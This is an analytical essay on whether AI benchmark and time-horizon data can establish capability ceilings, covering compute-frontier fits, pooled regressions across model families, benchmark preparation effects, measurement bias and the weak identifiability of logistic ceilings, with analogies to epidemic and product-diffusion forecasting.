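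| Test | Above the boundary, same period | Above the boundary, next period |
|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 1.4% | 4.8% |
| IFEval | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| BBH | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| MuSR | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| GPQA | 0.1% | 0.4% |

The shares in the middle column are below 2 percent, so the fitted boundaries were somewhat higher than a true 98th percentile. Some increase in the next period is normal when a fit is applied to new data. The increase for MATH is too large to explain that way, and its share exceeded the target in all three comparisons. The share for IFEval clearly exceeded it only in the first. When the reanalysis assigned models to periods at random, most of the difference between the two tests whose boundaries moved and the four whose boundaries were stable disappeared, which suggests that the difference was due to time.

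The most likely reason is better post-training. Zhang and colleagues found that base models were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH and IFEval, so post-training could raise scores much more on the two tests where the boundary moved.

Leaked test questions could also have raised the mathematics scores. Zhang and colleagues looked for leaks in a related test, the 2025 AIME competition, by checking whether models released after the competition did better on it than their scores on older mathematics problems predicted. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15, from 90 models). This is weak evidence against leaks in AIME, but it doesn't rule out leaks in MATH, because its problems were public before any of these models existed.

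The check covering the longest period used the newly evaluated models, which were released between April 2024 and March 2026 and included new families such as Qwen3 and Gemma 3. On most tests, the best new scores still fell below the boundaries fitted to the leaderboard. The main exceptions were again on MATH, where the boundary rose mostly at the high-compute end. For the other tests, this is better evidence of stability than the quarterly comparisons, because some of these models appeared a year after the leaderboard closed.

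### The "size-determined ceiling"

Zhang and colleagues describe this pattern by saying that some tasks "quickly hit a stable, size-determined ceiling", while the ceiling for others, notably mathematics, keeps moving. A second model in the same paper gives reasons to doubt the phrase. It estimates the 98th percentile from parameter count and release date together, using both the leaderboard and the newer models. For models with 13 billion parameters, it gives these boundaries at the two ends of the data:

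| Test | Earliest | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 3% | 94% |
| MMLU-Pro | 15% | 52% |

The rise on MATH is very large, but the boundary for MMLU-Pro also more than tripled with no change in model size. Guessing gives about 10 percent on a test with ten options, so the best small models went from slightly above chance to answering half the questions correctly. Estimates at the ends of a time trend are usually the least reliable, but only an enormous error could make a stable ceiling look like a rise of 37 points.

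By the end of the data, the fitted effect of model size was larger on MATH than on MMLU-Pro, so it is not specific to MMLU-Pro either. Measured as the gain in log odds (the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers) per unit of log size, the effect was 0.76 on MATH and 0.47 on MMLU-Pro, where it had been zero at the start. Size adds few percentage points on MATH only because a small model at 94 percent has little left to gain.

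MMLU-Pro has a nearly stable boundary in one analysis and a rising one in the other partly because the first holds training compute fixed and the second holds the number of parameters fixed. Training a 13-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens takes about 8 × 10^22 operations, while training it on 15 trillion takes about 1.2 × 10^24. Developers have trained small models on more and more text, so some of the rise from 15 to 52 percent in the second analysis reflects extra compute. The final 52 percent is also close to the 56 percent that the first analysis gives for 10^24 operations. "Compute-determined" would fit these results better than "size-determined".

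The quarterly comparisons are also bad at detecting slow change. If a boundary rises by one or two points a quarter, few new models will score above the previous quarter's boundary, and it will look stable in every comparison. Over three years, the same drift would add 12 to 24 points.

### Models that can reason before answering

Even at fixed compute, the stability may depend on how the leaderboard runs its tests. According to Hugging Face's *Leaderboards documentation*, BBH, GPQA, MuSR and MMLU-Pro are scored as multiple choice. The software compares the probabilities that a model assigns to the listed options, so the model never writes out its reasoning. On MATH and IFEval, the model writes its own answer. The four stable boundaries all come from the multiple-choice tests, which gave models no chance to work through the problem first, and such reasoning was the main advance in post-training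 during this period.

Results for Qwen3-4B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, suggest how much this could matter. It has 4 billion parameters, and Alibaba pretrained it on about 36 trillion tokens, which took roughly 9 × 10^23 operations. It can answer directly or write out a long chain of reasoning first. The MMLU-Pro scores below come from the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) and the GPQA scores from the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025).

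| Test | Boundary at 10^24 operations | Qwen3-4B, answering directly | Qwen3-4B, thinking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 56% | 58% | 70% |
| GPQA | 42% | 42% | 56% |

The model scores almost exactly at the boundary without thinking and about 14 points above it on both tests with thinking. The comparison with the boundary is imprecise because Alibaba used its own test procedure and a harder selection of GPQA questions. The comparison between the two modes is much more precise, and it shows how far a score can rise with no additional pretraining.

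Later small models have gone further. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, reports MMLU-Pro scores of 82.5 percent for its 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model and 79.1 percent for the 4-billion-parameter one. Both are far above the fitted boundary of 52 percent for 13 billion parameters, though again under different test conditions. But these gains came with more computation at test time, which a chart of pretraining compute doesn't include. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests models independently, found that each of the small Qwen3.5 models generated more than 230 million tokens on its standard tests, significantly more than frontier models did.

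Small models have been improving quickly. Epoch AI estimates that models that run on one high-end gaming graphics card match the best models of any size from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warns that small open models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be somewhat longer.

Zhang and colleagues could accept nearly all of this. They describe their boundaries as summaries of the models they observed, under the methods and test procedures of the time. If a new kind of recipe appeared, they would expect too many later models to score above the old boundary, and they would fit a new one. Their wording about a ceiling is stronger than their definition supports.

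### Planning a training run

Zhang and colleagues intended the boundaries for budgeting. In their summary for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, they describe a boundary as the best performance "reliably achievable" with a given amount of compute. For a developer with 10^24 operations available, that is about 56 percent on MMLU-Pro under the leaderboard's procedure. To reach 75 percent, the developer would need more compute or a method that was rare among the models in the data.

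The word "reliably" needs some care, because a team of ordinary skill that trains one model will probably fall short of the boundary. The boundary is the 98th percentile, so about 98 percent of comparable models score at or below it. If each attempt at post-training were an independent draw from the same population, the team would need about 34 attempts for an even chance of reaching it. A skilled team may need far fewer, because many of the models on the leaderboard are hobbyists' experiments. For a less experienced team, the median is a safer guide, and on MATH it is only 21 percent.

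A planner also needs a recent boundary. The estimate of 54 percent for MATH is based on all the leaderboard's models up to March 2025, but by the end of the longer data set the best 13-billion-parameter models were scoring about 94 percent. Frequent updates don't require testing every model. Zhang and colleagues found they could recover nearly the same boundaries from a well-chosen subset, with about 20 percent of the usual testing effort, and 5 percent for GPQA and MuSR.

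The boundaries are least useful for the largest training runs. Zhang and colleagues compared periods only at levels of compute that appeared in both, to avoid extrapolating. The leaderboard models used for the estimates at 10^24 operations are already sparse at that level and stop at about 10^25. An estimate for a run of 10^26 would therefore depend on the untested shape of the sigmoid beyond the data.

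## The view that regressions across systems cannot establish a ceiling

Even a curve fitted near the top of the data joins models from different developers, so it doesn't show what would happen if one of those developers trained a larger model in the same way. On the most sceptical view, a regression across systems reveals a limit only if four things are true:

- The curve shows what scaling up a given system would do.
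- The data fix the level at which the curve flattens.
- The test could have registered higher scores.
- Future training recipes will resemble those in the sample.

No single author states this whole argument. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*. They argue that comparisons of published models can't by themselves separate cause from coincidence, and that an effect averaged over many families may not hold for a particular one. But they discuss research on large models in general rather than ceilings, and they leave aside whether a benchmark measures ability well, a concern that comes from the literature on saturated tests. *Hinted Scaling Laws* reports that a sigmoid fitted to scores near zero is almost unconstrained, which bears on the level where the curve flattens. Cai and colleagues find a single global curve inadequate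 and note that the families in their data are not a random sample of all possible families.

### Three families that improve at the same rate

A line fitted to pooled data from several model families can give a badly wrong estimate of the effect of scale. In an invented example, three families, P, Q and R, take the same test, and each gains exactly 10 points per tenfold increase in training compute.

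| Family | 10^22 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | 60% | | |
| Q | | 52% | 62% | |
| R | | | 54% | 64% |

The least-squares line through all six scores rises by only 4.2 points per tenfold increase in compute. It passes through 57 percent at 10^23.5 operations and reaches 90 percent after another 7.9 tenfold increases, at about 10^31.4. R's developer only has to continue R's own line, which reaches 90 percent at 10^27.6. The pooled line therefore overstates the compute required by a factor of about 6,000, which could easily make an expensive project look impossible.

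The pooled slope is a weighted average of the slope within families, which is 10, and the slope between families, which is only 2 because the family averages are 55, 57 and 59. The slope between families gets almost three-quarters of the weight because compute varies more between families than within them. It is lower than the slope within families because, with the same compute, Q would score 8 points less than P, and R would score 8 points less than Q. This could happen if, for example, the developers of small models took more care over their data.

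Family fixed effects solve the problem in this example. The regression becomes

score = a_f + b log₁₀ C

where a_f is a separate constant for family f, C is training compute and b is the slope that all families share. Fitting it amounts to measuring each model's score and compute relative to its family's average. Every family then has one model half a step below average in log compute and 5 points below in score, and another equally far above, so b comes out at 10.

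If larger models also have better recipes, pooling overstates the slope instead. Suppose Q scores 64 and 74 and R scores 78 and 88, so each family is 4 points better than the one before at equal compute. Each family still gains 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, but the pooled slope is 12.9. If P's developer used that slope to plan a hundredfold increase, it would expect 26 more points and get 20. The pooled line might still forecast the industry as a whole fairly well if recipes keep improving as budgets grow.

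Pooling can even produce a plateau that none of the families has. If R scores 48 and 58, and P and Q score as in the table, the averages at the four levels of compute are 50, 56, 55 and 58. These averages appear to level off in the high fifties, although every family is still gaining 10 points per step.

### Practice for the test

Training recipes differ in how much they train a model on the kind of task in the test. A developer might include question-and-answer text in the pretraining data, or choose the data mix that gives the best benchmark scores. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) distinguishes this from cheating with leaked test questions.

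One study compared 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At equal pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than earlier ones. The researchers then gave every model the same fine-tuning, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. Afterwards, the difference between newer and older models was about half a point on both tests and no longer statistically significant.

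To check this explanation, the team fine-tuned copies of the older models and compared them with the originals. The copies scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K, similar to the actual gap between newer and older models. The difference disappeared when the team gave both groups the same additional training.

Newer models' lead also depended on the format of the test. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, the usual procedure compares the probability a model assigns to each possible answer, without showing it a list of options. Newer models had no significant lead under this procedure, but they led by 12 and 11 points when the team rewrote the same questions as multiple choice. Memorized questions can't easily explain the difference, because only the format had changed.

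The Pythia results show how this can produce a false limit. Every Pythia model scored no better than chance, so a chart of Pythia alone would have suggested that scaling was useless. After all the families received the same fine-tuning, Pythia improved with compute much as Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 did.

Practice can also distort comparisons over time. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues plotted the best score at each level of compute and found that adjusting for practice cut the apparent improvement since November 2023 to about a sixth of its original size on MMLU and a fifth on GSM8K. Some gains that look like the result of better algorithms may therefore come from better preparation for the benchmarks. The models predate the reasoning training that began in late 2024, so the result doesn't show how much of the later progress has the same cause.

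These experiments count against regressions on raw scores, but they give fairly good support for pooling model families after common preparation. Once every model had this preparation, a single curve across families explained 99 percent of the variation on MMLU and 96 percent on GSM8K. The persuasion and vision-language studies likewise gave all their open models identical training. Outsiders usually can't do this with the leading closed models, which are the most relevant to a ceiling. König and colleagues add that the adjusted scores measure how well a model adapts to a task, which may not be the same as what it gained from pretraining.

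### A regression run backwards

A 2026 dispute about the size of closed models shows how much an extrapolation across families can depend on small decisions. For *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 questions about increasingly obscure facts, such as when a particular university opened. A model has to store such facts because it can't work them out, so the number it can recall should roughly indicate its parameter count. Li fitted a straight line relating scores to the logarithm of parameter count for open models of known size, then used it to estimate the size of closed models from their scores. The first version used 89 open models and estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has about 9.7 trillion parameters.

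Ceiling forecasts use the same arithmetic as estimates of GPT-5.5's size from its score. They estimate how large a model would have to be to reach a score that no open model has reached.

In *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (2026), Benjamin and Lawrence reran the analysis and found two main problems. One was in Li's scoring, which gave one point for a right answer, zero for a refusal and minus one for a wrong answer. According to Li's paper, negative averages were left unchanged, but the code raised any negative average for a difficulty level to zero. This mostly helped small models, which guess more and refuse less. Without the adjustment, scores fell from about 0.05 to -0.39 for models with under a billion parameters, but only from 0.57 to 0.51 for models with over 500 billion.

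Raising the small models' scores had made the line too flat. A score 10 points higher implied 4.8 times as many parameters on the original line, but only 2.3 times as many on the corrected one. The difference compounds for a model whose score lies beyond the data.

Benjamin and Lawrence also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong. The expected answer to one, about which country Cape Simpson is in, was "Greenland", although Alaska and Antarctica have capes of the same name. With both corrections, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90 percent interval from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. They took the gap between this estimate and the original as evidence that the method was unreliable for the largest models, and didn't claim that their own figure was right.

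Li accepted much of this. In the revised paper, Li stops penalizing wrong answers, removes ambiguous questions and reports ranges instead of single figures. Li estimates that GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion, and warns that only two of the models used to fit the line have more than a trillion. The revised line explains 91 percent of the variation in scores and the original explained 92 percent, yet their estimates differ by a factor of two. Li also reports that changing the penalty for wrong answers moves estimates by a factor of two or three while barely affecting the fit.

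Differences in post-training create a further problem, even within one developer's product line. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 72.6 percent of the questions correctly, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, only 51.1 percent. On one set of hard questions, the older model declined to answer 15 percent and the newer one 85 percent. Li thinks most of the gap in accuracy comes from the higher refusal rate. If the gap were attributed to size, the newer model would appear about 22 times smaller, since a tenfold increase in parameters adds about 16 points. A family constant wouldn't correct this if an analyst put both models in the same family.

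### Missing models and wrong compute figures

Developers don't publish every model they train, and their choices about which to publish can change the slope of a fit. Suppose half of all models trained with 10^23 operations score 40 percent and half score 60, while half of those trained with 10^24 score 50 percent and half score 70. The average gain from a tenfold increase is 10 points. If developers abandon the 10^23 models that score 40 but release all the 10^24 models because they cost so much, the published models average 60 percent at both levels. An analyst who saw only those models would conclude that more training compute had stopped improving scores.

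Selection can also make returns look higher than they are. König and colleagues point to evidence that some developers privately test many versions of a model on a benchmark and publish only the best score. If the scores of equally good versions vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 2 points, picking the best of ten adds about 3 points on average. When only the richest developers do this, and they also train the largest models, the published curve is too steep. A regression on published scores can't show which kind of selection is stronger because it lacks the necessary data.

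A regression across many published models can also contain less independent evidence than the number of models suggests. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, studied more than 4,000 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard and noted that many are modified versions or mergers of a few base models. Treating them as independent makes a fitted curve look more certain than it is. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues accounted for this in their own regression by using standard errors that allow errors to be correlated within a model family.

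Errors in estimated compute have a more predictable effect. If they are random and unrelated to true compute or to scores, then

fitted slope = true slope × V/(V + E)

where V is the variance of true log compute across the models and E is the variance of the errors. Random errors in the scores add scatter but don't flatten the line. Errors in compute do, because they spread the points out horizontally without any matching change in score.

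Suppose the true slope is 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, the standard deviation of true compute is one tenfold step, and the standard deviation of the errors in estimated compute is half a step, or a factor of about 3. The fitted slope is then 8. If the analyst keeps only leading models, whose true compute may have a standard deviation of just half a step, the same errors reduce the slope to 5. A gain of 30 points would then seem to require a millionfold increase in compute, although a thousandfold increase would be enough.

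Random errors flatten the whole line, but errors concentrated among the largest models, like the overestimates Kaplan described for Claude, can make a straight line seem to level off.

### What separate constants and slopes can repair

Family constants remove any difference in recipe that affects all of a family's models equally. The persuasion study's finding that larger models persuade better held when these constants were included. But a family contributes to the slope only if it has at least two models at different scales, so a closed model alone in its family contributes nothing. The constants also can't correct for a developer giving its larger models better data or more post-training than its smaller ones.

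Giving each model family its own constant in the regression can make errors in compute more damaging. The constants remove the differences between families, and error may make up a larger share of the smaller differences that remain within them. An error that affects a whole family equally on a log scale does not cause this problem, because the family's constant absorbs it.

A constant also leaves every family with the same slope. A regression with *random slopes* lets each group have its own slope and estimates how widely the slopes vary around the average. Hardy and colleagues applied this to the leaderboard, with groups defined by architecture, benchmark, contributor and type of post-training. The ratio of the squared average effect of model size to the total variance of the slopes was 1.12. At that ratio, if a tenfold increase in size adds 10 points on average, the slopes have a combined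 standard deviation of about 9.4 points, so the average is a poor guide to any particular case.

However, much of that variation comes from sources other than model families. Differences between benchmarks account for 30 percent of it, contributors for 17 percent and architectures for 13 percent. In the same example, architecture alone would give a standard deviation of about 3.4 points. That is a problem for long extrapolations, but nearly all the slopes would still be positive.

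Hardy and colleagues found a much more consistent relationship with size when they estimated a general ability from answers to individual questions. On a scale where 1 means that the slope doesn't vary at all, general ability scored 0.97 and raw benchmark scores 0.53, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable. The finding that larger models have more general ability therefore holds up well after allowing for who submitted a model and how they post-trained it.

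The same study also found that, after accounting for general ability, the part of performance specific to GPQA, the science test, hardly rose with model size. A tenfold increase in size added 0.07 units to it, compared with 1.05 to general ability. Hardy and colleagues describe this as diminishing returns for complex reasoning, but that is a stronger claim than the numbers support. Larger models can still score higher on GPQA because their general ability improves. The result shows only that size adds little to GPQA performance beyond this effect, so it does not establish a ceiling.

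Some of Li's findings held up under even stricter checks. Benjamin and Lawrence added a constant for each of 33 model families and found that newer open models still did no better on obscure facts than older ones of the same size. The effect of release date was at most 0.4 percentage points a month in either direction, compared with the 1.2 points expected if factual knowledge had followed the "densing law", an earlier claim that capability per parameter doubles every three to four months.

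This is about as close as a regression across families has come to supporting a real limit, and some of the support comes from outside the regression. A parameter can store only so much information, and earlier experiments found that models store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. But the limit applies to facts per parameter, so a developer can still get past any particular score by building a larger model, or perhaps by letting the model look things up.

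### Recipes outside the sample

In Li's data, the importance of the recipe also varies greatly with the skill. At a fixed number of parameters, scores rose by 0.03 percentage points a month on the factual test SimpleQA, 0.8 on MMLU-Pro and 2 on GPQA Diamond, a harder selection of the science questions. Each estimate comes from 10 to 30 models and may partly reflect training aimed at the tests. Still, a limit estimated in January from model size and GPQA scores could be more than 20 points too low by December, even for models of the same size.

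Statistical intervals don't cover this risk. Cai and colleagues' intervals allow for the spread among existing families, but the data don't show how far outside that spread a family with a new kind of training might fall, which is why their remark about the sample matters.

Smaller changes can also upset a trend. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had predicted task scores from pretraining loss. Only 18 (39 percent) improved smoothly enough to follow the expected formula. On the others, scores jumped suddenly, rose and then fell, got worse with scale, or showed no clear pattern. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, performance rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another that differed in details such as the number of answer choices. Lourie and colleagues conclude that researchers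 have to check for a trend in their own setting before relying on it.

Defenders of pooled fits can argue that a pattern found in many very different model families is probably not a quirk of one family's training recipe. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), for example, reports results for probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, here for safety purposes. In each of five model families, the probe's error followed a power law in model size.

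The slopes differed widely, though. Each doubling of model size multiplied the error by 0.76 in the Qwen3.5 family and by 0.93 in the Ministral-3 family. At those rates, halving the error requires a model about 6 times larger in the first family and about 750 times larger in the second. The five families are good evidence that the power law is general, but an average of their slopes would poorly predict how error falls with size in either Qwen3.5 or Ministral-3.

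The same reasoning could support a ceiling if several families with different recipes each levelled off at about the same score on a test where higher scores were possible. A pooled curve that flattens isn't evidence that this has happened, since the flattening may come from where the families' scores fall relative to each other, as it did when R scored 48 and 58.

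## Whether data from below a ceiling can locate it

An analyst can read a ceiling directly from the data if several model families have already levelled off at the same score. But most ceiling forecasts are made while performance is still rising, so the analyst has to infer the ceiling's height from the shape of the curve below it. With a logistic curve, the usual choice, data from below about half the ceiling give very little information about its height.

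### Two ceilings, one early curve

The formula for a logistic curve is

y = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where y is performance at time t, K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate and t₀ is the inflection point, when y equals half of K. Long before t₀, the exponential in the denominator is much larger than 1, so

y ≈ K e^(r(t − t₀)) = (K e^(−r t₀)) × e^(rt)

K and t₀ now appear only in the combination K e^(−r t₀). Doubling K and moving t₀ later by one doubling time (ln 2/r) leaves this combination unchanged, so the early curve stays the same. Early data can determine the growth rate and the value of the combination, but infinitely many pairs of K and t₀ give that value.

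Each doubling of the ceiling therefore delays the inflection point by only one doubling time. If performance doubles every four months, a ceiling 1,024 times higher (ten doublings) delays it by 40 months. The table compares two invented time-horizon curves that differ in this way, one with a ceiling of 16 hours and the other with a ceiling of 16,384 hours, or about eight years of full-time work. Month 0 is the lower curve's inflection point.

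| Month | Lower curve (hours) | Higher curve (hours) | Lower curve as share of its ceiling | Higher divided by lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −16 | 0.94 | 1.0 | 6% | 1.06 |
| −12 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 11% | 1.13 |
| −8 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 20% | 1.25 |
| −4 | 5.3 | 8.0 | 33% | 1.5 |
| 0 | 8.0 | 16 | 50% | 2 |
| 4 | 10.7 | 32 | 67% | 3 |
| 8 | 12.8 | 64 | 80% | 5 |

A logistic curve falls below the exponential it initially follows by a percentage equal to the share of its ceiling it has reached, so at half its ceiling it is 50 percent below. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the confidence interval for a model's time horizon often extends a factor of two in both directions. A single measurement with that much uncertainty can't separate the two curves until the one with the lower ceiling reaches half of it. At that point, the other curve has reached only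 a thousandth of its own ceiling.

Averaging several models reduces the error. If nine models had independent errors of this size, their average would be accurate to within a factor of about 1.26, and the curves differ by that much at about a fifth of the lower ceiling. But this assumes the analyst already knows the exponential. In practice, the analyst has to estimate r from the same data, and a slightly lower r can look like the start of the bend.

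Errors that affect the newest models most are especially troublesome. The same METR analysis found that reasonable alternatives to the logistic curve behind each horizon lower recent models' horizons by up to 35 percent, with smaller changes for most others. A logistic trend that has reached a third of its ceiling is only 33 percent below the exponential it follows early on. Changing only how the horizons are calculated could therefore make an early bend appear or disappear.

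Errors common to all the models matter less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, estimated that a systematic error in the human task times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. Such an error multiplies every horizon, and any ceiling, by the same factor without changing the date at which the trend bends. However, METR may have used stronger professionals to time the harder tasks, which could distort the doubling time too. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

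Early data can still rule out low ceilings. If growth is logistic and the data show that performance is less than 20 percent below the exponential, the ceiling must be more than five times the current level, but the data give no upper bound on it.

### Four trends that fit METR's data

METR says it did not fit a logistic trend to its time horizons partly because small differences in data from only the left side of the curve can lead to "wildly different asymptotes".

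A 2026 Bayesian reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, tested how well the data determine the shape of the trend. Like the capability score of Ho and colleagues, it estimates task difficulty and model ability together. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time people need, plus a random amount for each task, because tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. A task one standard deviation harder than usual for its length is as hard for AI as a typical task 4.7 times as long. A model's ability depends on its release date, plus a random amount for each model.

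The reanalysis then compared four trends in ability. A linear trend makes the time horizon grow exponentially, and a quadratic trend makes it grow faster than that. A power law can produce either pattern or slower growth, and a saturating trend follows an S-curve to a ceiling. The data ran up to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

All four trends fitted about equally well. Their ELPD-LOO scores, which sum the log probabilities a fit gives to observations left out of it (higher is better), differed by at most about 6 points. The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes, was 0.067 for every trend. A perfect score is zero, and always predicting 50 percent would score 0.25. Adding METR's older data narrowed the largest gap in ELPD-LOO to about 3 points.

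The forecasts differed much more. The table shows when each trend reaches a 50 percent success rate on tasks that take a person one month and on tasks that take 125 years. The reanalysis connects the 125-year threshold with forecasts of automated coding. The ranges are 95 percent credible intervals.

| Trend in ability | One-month tasks | 125-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
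| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

The last row's forecast that AI will stop short of month-long tasks probably comes more from the assumptions than from the data. The middle of an S-curve is almost straight. Between 27 and 73 percent of its full range, a logistic curve differs from a straight line by at most about 2 percent of that range. An S-curve with a very high ceiling could therefore fit the same data as the straight line and go on to reach one month. If the saturating fit almost never does so, its priors must have made such ceilings unlikely. AI coding assistants chose these priors for the reanalysis, and its author judged them reasonable. A fifth trend, in which ability becomes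 infinite on some date, also depended on its priors, since the data hardly moved the estimated date from its prior.

The power law allowed for a slowdown, but the fit gave no support for one. This is evidence only that no bend had begun by December 2025.

Even a large change in the past can be hard to confirm. In a comment on the reanalysis, Tomas Korenblit, a data science student, described fitting a line with one bend, which fell in early 2024. The slope rose from 0.41 before the bend to 3.14 after it. In a weighted combination of this fit and a straight line, the bent line got 64 percent of the weight. Korenblit called this "a lean, not a clear win", because the two fitted almost equally well. If the data can barely confirm a nearly eightfold change in slope that has already happened, they can't be expected to locate a future one.

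Later models have been ahead of the straight-line trend. That trend reaches a one-month horizon in September 2028. Counting back at the estimated 4.3 months per doubling puts it at about 5 hours in November 2026 if a month means 167 working hours, or about 21 hours if it means 730 calendar hours. By then, the newest models' horizons were around a working week. This favours the trends that curve upwards, but a week is still short of the month that the saturating trend almost never reached.

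### Epidemics and new products

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they predict the final size of an outbreak from its early cases. In *Limits of Predicting Epidemic Outbreaks*, Prasse, Achterberg and Van Mieghem fitted logistic curves to simulated outbreaks and to Dutch covid cases up to 9 April 2020. They found that tiny changes in the data caused large changes in the forecast (the problem is "ill-conditioned"), and that a close fit to the cases so far did not imply an accurate forecast.

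Data that already show a slowdown may still not locate a ceiling. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted a model to Spain's active covid cases up to 29 March 2020, two weeks into the national lockdown, when the curve was already bending. The fit gave a 26 percent chance that the lockdown would bring cases to a peak and a 74 percent chance that it would only slow their growth. Cases peaked around 18 April, but Spain had closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, the day after the data ended, so the outcome doesn't show whether the forecast was right.

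In their model, every lockdown slows the growth in cases. If the lockdown is strong enough, cases peak and fall. If it is too weak, they keep growing exponentially at a lower rate. The two outcomes can look alike while growth is slowing. A logistic curve always levels off, so fitting one to the slowdown will produce a ceiling even if growth is about to continue at a lower rate. A slowdown in AI progress could likewise be read as the approach to a ceiling or as a shift to slower exponential growth.

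Perfect measurements would not have removed the uncertainty. Castro and colleagues also generated error-free data for a lockdown that fails and fitted the model to the growth phase alone. The possible paths still varied widely, and the lockdown succeeded in 3 percent of them.

Melikechi, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models*, simulated an outbreak among 10 million people in which each infected person initially infected three others. They then estimated that number from 1,000 noisy versions of the data, each running until more than half the population had caught the disease. The estimates ranged from 1.88 to 5.01, because very different rates of infection and recovery produce almost the same curve.

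The final size of this outbreak is nevertheless fairly predictable. In the standard equations, a disease with a basic reproduction number of 1.88 eventually infects about 76 percent of the population, and one with 5.01 infects about 99 percent. The range is narrow because the outbreak can't infect more people than the population contains, and the forecaster knows that number. Nobody knows a comparable maximum for the length of task that an AI system can complete.

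In marketing models of how a new product spreads, the ceiling is the number of people who will eventually buy it. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, noted that the estimated ceiling is often close to the number who have bought the product so far. Across twelve innovations, a 10 percent rise in observed buyers went with a rise of roughly 5 percent in the estimated ceiling. The estimates also rose this way in simulated data that followed the model exactly, so a wrong model can't be the only cause. Under realistic conditions, the estimated ceiling could be 20 percent too low.

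In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, Modis (2007) reports the same tendency after fitting between 15,000 and 20,000 logistic curves. The fitted curve levels off as early and as low as the procedure allows, and noisier data make this worse. Modis usually compensates by weighting the data in several ways and keeping the fit with the highest ceiling. Even so, one forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18 percent too low ten years later. This bias may partly explain why the sigmoid of Ge and colleagues flattened not far above the newest model in its data, at a ceiling that later models soon passed.

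### When a ceiling can be estimated

The estimates improve greatly once the data pass the inflection point. Debecker and Modis ran about 35,000 simulated fits for *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994). If the data cover at least half the curve and each point is accurate to better than 10 percent, the estimated ceiling is within 20 percent of the true one, with 90 percent confidence. METR's measurements are far less precise than that, with intervals that often extend a factor of two either way and sometimes much further.

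Estimates of an outbreak's final size can settle soon after a turning point, as they did for SARS in Toronto in 2003. The outbreak's second phase reached its turning point around 24 May. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* uses data up to 25 May to estimate a final total of 223 cases, with an interval from 200 to 247. With four more days of data the estimate rose to 271, and from 2 June it stayed close to 249, just outside the original interval.

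But the same outbreak had already levelled off once, in late March, and escalated again about a month later. A good estimate of the first phase's total would have been far too low for the outbreak as a whole. Likewise, data from well past an inflection point can locate the ceiling of one training method but not that of the next. Developers can collect such data for one method by holding the recipe fixed and continuing a training run until the curve flattens.

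Outside knowledge can take the place of late data. The early data already fix K e^(−r t₀), so anyone who learns the date of the inflection point can calculate the ceiling. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* applies this idea to the Zika outbreaks in Brazil in 2015 and 2016. The mosquitoes that spread Zika become scarce there from May each year, so the inflection point probably came before May 2016. Using this information considerably improved the estimate of the outbreak's final size. The date has to be fairly accurate, though. If performance doubles every four months, an error of one year in the inflection point changes the ceiling eightfold.

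Before fitting a logistic curve, Modis asks for a reason to expect logistic growth, namely that something multiplies and competes for a limited resource. Product sales meet this condition because the number of potential buyers is limited. For AI time horizons, the best candidates for the limited resource are inputs such as chips and money. These can show when growth will get harder, but not the longest task a system could ever complete.

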